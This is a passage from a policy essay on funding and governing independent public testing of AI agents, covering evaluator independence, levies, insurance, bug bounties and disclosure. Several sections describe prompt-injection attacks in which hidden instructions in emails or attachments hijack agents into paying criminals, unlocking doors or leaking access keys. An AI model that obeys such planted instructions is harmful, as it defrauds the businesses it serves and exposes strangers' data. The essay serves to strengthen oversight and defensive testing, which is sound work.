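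*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less outside scrutiny than company accounts or food. That strengthens one reply to questions like Aswad's about meaningful oversight, which is that an imperfect evaluator with deep access is better than none. The reply is probably right as long as customers treat the evaluator's reports as help for Anthropic's own safety work. It would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence that Claude is safe until someone other than Anthropic can choose and dismiss the evaluator.

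### Conflicts that funding rules miss

An evaluator can refuse all payment from developers and still have close ties to them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked on those companies.

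Bond ratings provide some evidence that a rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, can influence its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two investors that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which those investors had important stakes, and the difference was greater for stakes that were larger or held longer. But a nonprofit's donor has less formal power than a large shareholder, so donors' effect on AI evaluators could be smaller.

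Donors' interests can also conflict. An Anthropic employee who gives money to an evaluator might benefit from a lenient report on Claude or a harsh report on a rival. Many donors also say they want to make AI safer, and they may be sincere. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, and replies that the problem is structural, regardless of what individuals intend.

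An evaluator's ties to an AI company are a good reason to ask for better rules, but they don't show that the evaluator has changed a finding. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a result that an evaluator had softened or withheld. It would also be hard to exclude everyone who has worked at an AI company or taken money from its employees, because few people have the skills to do this testing.

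Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), identifies gaps in AEF-1. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but it doesn't cover recent jobs, finished consulting work or job offers. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned share sale was discussing a job at Anthropic at the time, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". A former OpenAI employee contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't show the earlier job.

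The job talks are public because METR disclosed them separately, so its disclosures worked better than the checklist. But readers still have to guess how much the talks mattered. A stricter rule could bar anyone discussing a job with a developer from judging that developer's agents.

Other fields have rules that AEF-1 could copy. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations count ties to companies whose products compete with the one under review. They let people with such ties join the discussion but not vote. A testing programme could similarly let people with recent ties to a developer look for attacks but not rule on whether those attacks succeeded.

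A tester's investors may include a competitor of the company being tested. OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement for that reason alone. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

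Dependence on future access is the hardest gap to close. An evaluator may worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report, even if the evaluator takes no money and none of its staff want a job at the company. A conflict-of-interest policy can't fix this, because the developer decides whom to invite.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and rechecks

These cases combine four safeguards, and a programme could have one without the others. For example, METR takes no fee but still needs developers to give it access.

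A developer shouldn't be able to pick a lenient tester or dismiss a strict one. The programme could keep a list of qualified testers and assign them by lottery, as in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now select the companies that outside assessments depend on. As MITRE's experience shows, the programme should also choose which products to test, perhaps starting with the most widely used agents.

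Developers' money does less harm if it goes into a pool several years in advance and the amount doesn't depend on results. Contest prizes reward testers for breaking agents, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate their successes. Testers who want repeat business from a developer have an incentive to miss failures. Gujarat's bonus avoided both problems by rewarding accuracy. An AI programme could pay a similar bonus to the staff who judge the results, and keep prizes for the people who find new attacks.

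The contract should guarantee a fixed publication date, like the deadline in Google's fuzzing service, and let the developer point out errors first. No funder should be able to block publication, including a government, since American officials never released a study of 139 weaknesses. Publishing results may matter even more for agents than audit reports did for plants in Gujarat, because the regulator there could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, while a testing programme may have to rely solely on its readers' decisions.

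Someone outside the original testing team should repeat part of the work. For AI agents, this can be cheap. Suppose a tester reports that attacks on an email agent succeed 1% of the time, but the true rate is 3%. A second team reruns 500 attempts, chosen at random from the same test, and flags the report if ten or more succeed. This check would catch the false report about 93% of the time, and would wrongly flag an accurate one about 3% of the time. At 15 cents an attempt, it costs $75.

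The large programme would score each of its 50 agents weekly, producing 2,600 scores a year. Rechecking a fifth of them would cost $39,000 in model use, and rechecking all of them $195,000, about 1% of the budget. Staff would cost extra, and the second team would need access to the private test items and to the same version of each agent.

More frequent rechecks also reduce the penalty needed to keep testers honest. Suppose a tester cares only about money and gains *G* dollars by softening a result. If *q* is the chance of a recheck, *d* is the chance that a recheck exposes the false result, and *L* is what the tester loses when caught, then cheating pays if

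G > q × d × L

If a developer's repeat business is worth $200,000 to the tester and the programme rechecks a fifth of results, the tester must stand to lose about $1.1 million to be deterred from leniency. If the programme rechecks every result, about $215,000 is enough. Assigning testers by lottery would also reduce the gain from leniency, because a lenient tester could no longer expect the developer's next contract.

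Repeating a test can't show that the test was too easy. In Gujarat, the regulations fixed which pollutants the auditors had to measure, but a tester of AI agents chooses the attacks and scenarios. A tester who wanted to please the developer could leave out the hardest attacks, and every recheck would confirm the good score. To catch this, the programme would sometimes have to pay a second team to write its own attacks on the same agent, which would cost far more than $75. The second team also shouldn't be looking for work from the developer. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the rechecks weren't eligible to audit those plants, so they had no future business to protect.

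## Could taxpayers, a levy or insurers pay?

In Gujarat, a central pool paid the auditors, so no auditor had to please a factory to earn a fee. Taxpayers, AI companies or insurers could fund a similar pool for testing AI agents. Taxpayers and the AI industry could easily afford the $16 million a year that the large programme would cost, but insurers probably could not justify it yet. The three also differ in how long their funding would last and who could use it to influence the testers.

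### Taxpayers

When a government pays, the treasury holds the money and a public agency chooses the testers. Tax funding solves the free-rider problem because nobody can opt out of tax. It is also fairer than it may look, because testing benefits many people besides the agents' users. For example, if a criminal hijacks a customer's agent and diverts a payment, the supplier that was owed the money may suffer even if it has never used AI.

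Three public bodies already do related work.

| Body | Public funding | Main job | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (2025) | Research on serious risks from advanced AI | Research, free testing software and some test results |
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Standards, and testing by agreement with developers | Guidance and evaluations of some models |
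| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its launch (2024) | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models | Guidelines and codes of practice |

These sums aren't directly comparable, because they come from different years and each body does much more than test agents. None of the three has the job of running standing public tests of deployed agents.

The UK institute comes closest because it sponsors public contests and helps judge them. The large programme would use about a fifth of its yearly funding. But the institute is a research body, not a regulator, and it relies on developers to cooperate.

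CAISI has shown that a government agency can publish an unflattering comparison. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. That is close to the kind of result a public programme would publish. However, CAISI's job includes assessing foreign AI, and DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor of American companies. Publishing an equally bad result about an American developer would be a harder test of the agency's independence. The $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor would not have covered the large programme.

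The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and fine companies that break the rules. The Office also gets technical assistance from METR, which runs on donations. But it oversees only some agents, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a start-up built the small business's email agent on another company's model, national authorities would mostly be responsible for it. Because the Office evaluates models to enforce the law, it also has to keep much of what it learns confidential.

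The main weakness of public funding is that it depends on politics. President Trump scrapped the previous administration's safety review of AI models in January 2025 and signed an order reviving a version of it 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The signed order gave the government 30 days to examine a powerful new model before release, down from 90 in a draft. A consultant cited by PPC Land attributes the delay in signing to industry pressure, including from a former White House adviser on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version of the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

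A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may therefore be reluctant to pay for tests that could reveal flaws in their agents. A shortage of money could do as much damage, as the near-lapse of CISA's contract for the CVE catalogue showed. A multi-year contract would help with both problems, particularly if it went to an outside body that chose the testers and had a right to publish. Even then, a new government could decline to renew it.

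Taxpayers might also object to paying for quality control at some of the world's richest companies. Public money is easier to justify for comparing agents and publishing the results than for finding flaws that a developer should have found before selling its product.

### A fund that AI companies pay into

Koivula and Tlaie, fellows at two AI safety nonprofits, want the companies to pay. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading AI company might give it 0.05% of what it spends on buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment for general-purpose AI. A company's contribution would be

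0.0005 × its yearly capital spending on AI

Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. They compare this to the average audit bill of a large American company. The table also includes two spending levels at which one company's contribution would exactly cover the small or the large testing programme.

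| Capital spending on AI | Contribution | What it would buy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3.8 billion | $1.9 million | The small testing programme |
| $19 billion | $9.5 million | The cheaper version of the large programme |
| $32.4 billion | $16.2 million | The full large programme |
| $100 billion | $50 million | The full large programme three times over |

If the industry spent $300 billion, the fund would receive $150 million, about nine times what the large programme needs. The rest could pay for other work Koivula and Tlaie have in mind, such as assessing whether models pose severe risks to society.

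An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so they would no longer negotiate fees with the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie also propose moving assessors to a different company after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and punishing companies that retaliate.

The proposal is weak at the start because companies would join voluntarily, and one that disliked its results could leave. The nonprofit would have no power over a former member, so it could hardly punish that company for retaliating. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They point out that an independent organisation, the Meridian Institute,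 ran that fund at first. The Forum later took it over, which is a reason to write the separation into the new fund's rules.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a charge. Suppose two developers each use $20 billion of computing. One builds its own data centres and owes $10 million, while the other rents and may owe nothing, because rent is a running cost. The cloud company that owns the building might pay instead, or might argue that its customers use the machines for many things besides AI. The fund would need to count rented computing too. Its income would also fall whenever companies stopped building, even though businesses would still be using the agents already on the market.

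Rival companies that pool money have to be careful about antitrust law, which stops competitors from fixing prices or shutting each other out. Sharing the cost of testing does neither, but companies could use meetings about the fund to exchange launch dates. Large members could also write testing rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet. An independent administrator would reduce these risks, as Koivula and Tlaie argue. So would a charge set by law, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on the amount.

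### A tax on AI revenue

*We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*, a Fast Company article by three academics, suggests a progressive tax on revenue from AI products to help fund government-sponsored red teaming. Larger firms would pay a higher rate, to leave room for start-ups. The article also proposes that companies publish all red teaming results for products already on the market, so that firms of every size could learn from tests the largest had paid for.

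They don't propose any rates. Suppose a company paid nothing on its first $100 million of AI revenue, 0.01% on revenue between $100 million and $10 billion, and 0.05% on anything above that.

| AI revenue | Tax |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $90,000 |
| $30 billion | $11 million |

A revenue tax on two companies of the largest size would more than pay for the large programme. It also avoids the problem of rented data centres and raises more money as people use AI more. But somebody has to decide what counts as AI revenue. For example, a search engine may answer questions with AI but earn its money from advertising, and an office suite may include an agent at no extra charge.

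The tax would go to the treasury, so a legislature could spend it on something else unless the law reserved it for testing. Because the government would sponsor the red teaming, the agency in charge would face the same political pressures as one funded by general taxation.

Customers would probably pay part of any levy through higher prices, but the amount would be tiny. If companies sold $50 billion of agent services a year, the whole cost of the large programme would be 32 cents per $1,000 of sales. The small business might pay 39 cents more a year for its $100-a-month email agent.

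Testing could burden small developers more than the levy itself. A start-up may have to give testers access, answer their reports and repair the flaws, all with fewer engineers than Google has. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if outside assessment becomes too expensive for smaller firms, it will leave gaps across the market. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so the warning is unexpected from someone merely seeking more business. A levy could pay for small developers' tests, and the programme could test their agents less often unless many people used them.

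### The fee behind America's audit regulator

The United States already has a compulsory industry charge that pays for a watchdog. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects auditors of companies listed on US stock markets.

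The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, nearly all of it from fees. Listed companies pay most of the fees, in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. Ordinary companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. An auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company whose fee is overdue, which makes the fee hard to avoid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

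Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, and the fee funds the PCAOB's inspections of a sample of the auditor's work. Under the same system for AI, developers would keep choosing and paying their testers, and the levy would fund checks on the testers' work. This would be cheap, since rechecking every score in the large programme would use only about $195,000 of model time a year, but it would leave the main conflict of interest in place. A levy that also paid for the tests would cost more but do more to address that conflict.

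The PCAOB's history also shows the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and, between 2015 and 2017, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff could then improve those files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Funding the board through a compulsory fee did not prevent the leak. A fund for agent testing would similarly need to protect its private attacks and scenarios, and developers would want to hire its staff.

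A fee set by law doesn't protect a watchdog from politicians either, because a legislature can repeal a levy as well as cut a budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, though that part of the bill didn't become law.

### How car insurers came to fund crash tests

Insurers have a more direct reason than governments to care about safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association that inspected and insured boilers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it became the first TÜV, one of the inspection organisations that now check German cars, machinery and medical devices.

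American car insurers have paid for safety research since 1959 through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's staff decide what to test, crash the cars and publish a rating for each model. They buy most of the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to take part, as vendors did with MITRE's tests. Drivers ultimately pay for the research through their premiums.

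A sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims data from insurers that cover most of the US market. It can see which car models cost the most to insure and whether a new safety feature reduces claims. This helps insurers learn which kinds of crash to test for, set prices that match the risk, and find out whether the testing was worth the money.

Even a small reduction in claims would cover the cost of testing. If car insurers pay $200 billion a year in claims and spend $50 million on testing, the testing pays for itself if it cuts claims by 0.025%. An insurer could still free ride on the published ratings, but it would gain little by leaving because its share of the bill is so small compared with its claims.

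There is good evidence that the ratings reflect real safety. The institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Other improvements in the better-rated cars may explain some of that difference.

Manufacturers also learned to pass particular tests. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger's side, because some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. The institute could then add a passenger-side test because its funding didn't depend on the manufacturers or stop when the first test was finished. A developer could similarly train an email agent to resist instructions hidden in messages but not those hidden in attachments.

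### What insurers sell for AI agents

Insurance against AI failures is still new. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to insure AI agents, offers insurance tied to its own standard, AIUC-1. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, said it had obtained this insurance after testers ran more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult conversations. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. These can pay out if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI products since 2018.

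Some of this testing already continues after an agent goes on sale. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai calls the offering promising but says the assessors still have to prove their expertise and independence.

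Insurance could pay for regular testing without any new law. The developer or deployer that wants cover pays the premium and usually the cost of certification, and the insurer decides which tests count. An insurer that accepts a lenient test has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a better incentive to require strict tests than a tester normally has. The incentive is weaker if another company carries most of the risk, or if the insurer is cutting its requirements to win customers.

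But this isn't yet public testing, because a customer may see a certificate without seeing how often the agent failed. Insurers also have a reason to keep detailed results private, since better information lets them set better prices than their competitors. Car insurers overcame this problem by sharing the cost of ratings that all of them could use.

Many ordinary business policies are becoming less useful for AI. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude harm connected with generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted broader exclusions for several other kinds of cover. Insurers don't have to adopt these exclusions, but a business can't assume that its existing policy covers its agent.

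The small business may not even be insured if its agent obeys a hidden instruction and pays a criminal. The bank treats the payment as an authorised transfer from the right account. Some crime policies exclude or limit cover for money that the policyholder was tricked into handing over, and an insurer might argue that the payment was voluntary because the agent acted for the business. The owner should settle this in the policy's wording before connecting the agent to the bank.

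### Why AI agents are harder to insure than cars

Past claims are a less reliable guide to future claims for AI agents than for cars, because a car model stays much the same for years, while a developer can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. Insurers also have few claims involving agents to study, and a business may not know whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused a bad payment.

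The larger difficulty is that one weakness can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use the same agent, and in an average year criminals hijack the agent at five of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the hijackings are independent, it will almost never pay more than $1.5 million in a year, but if one attack exploits a shared weakness at half the businesses, it could owe $50 million. The insurer therefore has to hold far more money in reserve or limit what it covers.

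Koivula and Tlaie argue that lower premiums are harder to use as a reward for testing because AI risks are global and systemic. Car crashes, by contrast, rarely happen to half an insurer's customers on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie also want clearer liability laws, because a developer that never pays for the harm has little reason to buy insurance or earn a discount.

Shared weaknesses also make testing more valuable to an insurer, since finding one could prevent hundreds of claims. But the insurer needs enough customers to recover the cost. If the expected loss is $500 per business, an insurer with 1,000 customers expects to pay $500,000 a year in claims, so even preventing all of them would not cover the $1.9 million cost of the small programme. If insurers together covered 100,000 businesses, they would expect $50 million in claims, and the programme would pay for itself by preventing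 about 4% of them.

Insurers could prepare for that by agreeing now on how to record an agent's version, its tools and the cause of each loss, and by sharing those records without customers' names. Until they have enough claims data, they probably can't pay for a whole public programme, but they could pay a small share of its budget and help choose what it tests. They would care most about insured losses, so another payer would have to fund tests for harms that seldom lead to a claim, such as an agent quietly leaking a stranger's private messages.

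### What the law and the White House accord require

European law requires some adversarial testing but not a public programme. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the results, but developers can do this themselves. They can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

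The last exception matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, few outside organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. If nobody pays to train and keep more evaluators, a developer could truthfully report that it looked for one and failed. The code sets up no fund and names no other payer, so the developer will normally have to pay the evaluator or find one that has its own funding. Because the code covers models that could pose large-scale risks, it doesn't guarantee repeated tests of the finished agents that businesses use.

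The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with four steps, which Trump called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

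The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to hire their auditors, set up internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

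Each company will hire its own auditor and presumably pay it too, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Desai points out that the accord leaves open who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding tester and another a firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept the promise.

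Some signatories may do more than the accord asks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also says Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for evaluation, which is easier to reconcile with the rule against financial dependence because Accenture has many other clients.

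METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its work at Anthropic shows that independent funding doesn't guarantee open results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted, but readers must take much of the reasoning on trust.

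The accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". A law that only repeated those steps would require six companies to hire six auditors. If the law also required the companies to pay into one fund, and let that fund choose the testers and publish the scores, it could support a standing programme for less than each of the largest companies might have paid under Koivula and Tlaie's plan.

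## What must developers provide besides money?

Even if a levy funded a testing programme, a developer could still close the programme's user accounts. Most leading agents run on the developer's computers, so testers can reach them only while the developer allows it. A developer can also spoil a test less visibly, by supplying a version that no customer uses or by changing the agent halfway through.

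### What only developers and deployers can give

| Input | Who controls it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that stay open during testing | Developer | Abuse filters shut the testers out |
| The version customers use | Developer and deployer | The score describes a different product |
| Notice of changes | Developer and deployer | One score mixes two versions |
| Computing credits | Developer | The programme has to buy access |
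| A route for reports, with a deadline for answers | Developer and deployer | Known flaws stay open |

Abuse filters can't easily distinguish testers from criminals, because both send the same text. The programme therefore needs accounts that the developer won't close because of testing, with every other safeguard left on. This exemption barely affects the results for indirect attacks, since a real attacker only emails the small business and has no account to lose. It matters more for direct attacks, because bans slow criminals down. The developer could tell the programme when it would normally have closed an account, and the programme could count only the attacks that succeeded before then.

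Testers need help from more than one company to get the right version of an agent. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that testing a language model alone misses failures that arise when the model exchanges data with other services. For the email agent, one company may control the model and its filters, another may control the agent's instructions and tools, and the small business decides which accounts the agent may pay. The two companies would have to supply the current versions of their parts, while the programme could imitate a typical customer's settings.

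Suppose the developer replaces the email agent's model halfway through the week's 1,000 attempts. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on the old model and 5% on the new one, the week's score is 3%, which is wrong for both. Developers could prevent this by attaching a version number to each of the agent's replies and changing it whenever they change the model, instructions or filters. This would not reveal their plans to competitors.

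If developers don't provide credits, the programme could buy access for up to $7.1 million a year under the large budget. It should buy a few ordinary accounts either way, to check that developers haven't given testers a specially hardened version.

Developers have some good reasons to be careful about access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported, describes how developers restrict access for security reasons, leaving evaluators without the information they need. The risks it lists include stolen models, stolen passwords, and access that continues after an evaluation ends. But a public programme would mostly need black-box access (the paper's term for sending messages to the agent and watching what it does), which customers already have. Fear of theft is therefore a weak reason to refuse the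 programme altogether, though it is a good reason to limit who holds the accounts that are exempt from bans.

### Computer misuse law and safe harbour

Developers' terms of service generally forbid customers from bypassing an agent's safeguards, which is what testers try to do. A tester who breaks the terms can lose the account and might face a lawsuit. Testers also risk prosecution under computer misuse laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over some losses. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes unauthorised access a crime.

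In the United States, a tester who attacks an agent through their own account probably faces fairly little risk of prosecution. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the ban on exceeding authorised access narrowly, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A tester who hijacked the small business's agent without asking the owner would be in a much weaker legal position.

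Testers' legal protection also depends on the kind of flaw they find. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued at a 2024 workshop that laws protecting security testing should explicitly cover other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024)). A tester who shows that an agent will pay a criminal may therefore have more legal protection than one who shows that it treats customers with foreign names worse.

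A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed adding a technical safe harbour, a promise not to close those testers' accounts. According to the paper, the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were.

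In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, hosted by HackerOne, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It makes no promise about their accounts. It also tells researchers not to use tools that generate a lot of traffic, while the large testing programme would send each agent 10,000 saved attacks a week. The policy puts jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training) out of scope, so researchers who look for them can't be sure that the legal promise covers their work.

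OpenAI's help pages direct testers to a policy that explains how to request authorisation and which kinds of testing are in scope (OpenAI). Permission in advance helps a permanent programme more than a judgement of good faith afterwards. A contract would help even more if it named the accounts, set the volume of testing and sent disputes to an outside arbitrator.

A developer can permit testing only on its own systems. OpenAI tells bounty hunters who test connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the third parties' terms. An attack on the small business's real email agent could involve the model's developer, the agent's maker, the email provider and the bank, and any of them could object.

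### What developers' own bug bounties cover

Developers already pay outsiders to report some of the failures that a public programme would look for.

| Bounty | Agent failures it covers | Main exclusions | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Attacks that hijack an agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that cause harmful actions or steal data | Jailbreaks | Up to $30,000 |
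| Anthropic's bug bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure, including ways past the permission prompts in Claude Code | Jailbreaks and harmful content | $100 for reports that only lead to new warnings in the documentation |

OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). The $7,500 limit comes from a summary titled *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Google pays a basic rate of $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, with bonuses for exceptional reports (Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). One of Google's examples of a qualifying flaw is a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door (OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*). Before it launched the bounty, Google had paid over $430,000 for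 flaws in its AI products (SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

OpenAI's 50% rule excludes flukes but also some dangerous attacks. A malicious email that works 20% of the time would hijack about 200 agents if a criminal sent it to 1,000 businesses, yet it wouldn't qualify. The rule is also hard to apply, and OpenAI's announcement sets no number of attempts. If OpenAI tried each attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time.

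The security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and stole access keys in each case. Anthropic paid Guan only $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published a warning, so customers on older versions didn't know they were at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

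Bounties also restrict what finders can publish. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Any public score above zero reveals a flaw, so a testing programme that followed the policy strictly would need Anthropic's permission to publish any bad result.

OpenAI went further in one specialised bounty, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions on biological safety and requiring participants to keep all their prompts and findings secret (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). This secrecy makes sense when an answer could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less sense when the finding is that an email agent obeys strangers 3% of the time.

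### Reporting a flaw that many agents share

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. This works well when one company can fix the problem. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that no comparable rules existed for AI. If a flaw was in a model that other companies could build on, it wasn't clear whether the finder should tell only the developer or the deployers too. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a version of coordinated disclosure for AI flaws, including a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw.

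Many attacks also work on models from several developers. A disclosure policy that Anthropic closed in May 2026 asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several companies to report it to each one separately (HackerOne). Under its current policy, researchers are simply free to do so. A volunteer who finds an attack that works on nine models may not have time to test and report it nine times, but a programme with access to all nine could do so in an afternoon.

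The programme should give the full details of an attack to developers first, because telling deployers at the same time would make a leak much more likely. Suppose an attack affects agents from six developers and 500 deployers, and each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details before the publication date. The chance of at least one leak is about 6% if the programme tells only the developers, but more than 99% if it also tells the deployers. Deployers could instead get a warning without the details, such as advice to approve payments by hand until further notice. Developers would have to pass this warning on to their customers, because the programme doesn't know who most of the deployers are.

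Developers' promises to answer reports are weak. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same, but neither commits to a date for a fix. A programme could ask developers to confirm or dispute each finding within, say, two weeks, and publish its score on schedule whether or not they reply.

No widely used identifier scheme covers all these flaws, though the CVE catalogue includes some of them. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released fixes or other protections, and Anthropic gave its flaw a CVE number (eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*). OpenAI also assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks and other ways around a model's policies, and generally flaws on its own servers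 (OpenAI 2025).

A company can repair flaws on its own servers without customers having to act, so leaving them out is reasonable for ordinary software. But a repair to an agent may only reduce an attack's success rate, say from 10% to 2%, and the small business would want to know that before it stopped checking payments. The AI Vulnerability Database, a nonprofit project, has its own identifiers for AI failures, but neither Anthropic's bounty policy nor OpenAI's numbering policy mentions them. A testing programme could fill part of this gap by numbering each family of attacks and listing the agents each family works on, with the success rate and date of the last test.

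### When a test reaches outsiders

Testing an agent poses risks to testers, developers and customers, and the agent can also harm people who have no connection to it.

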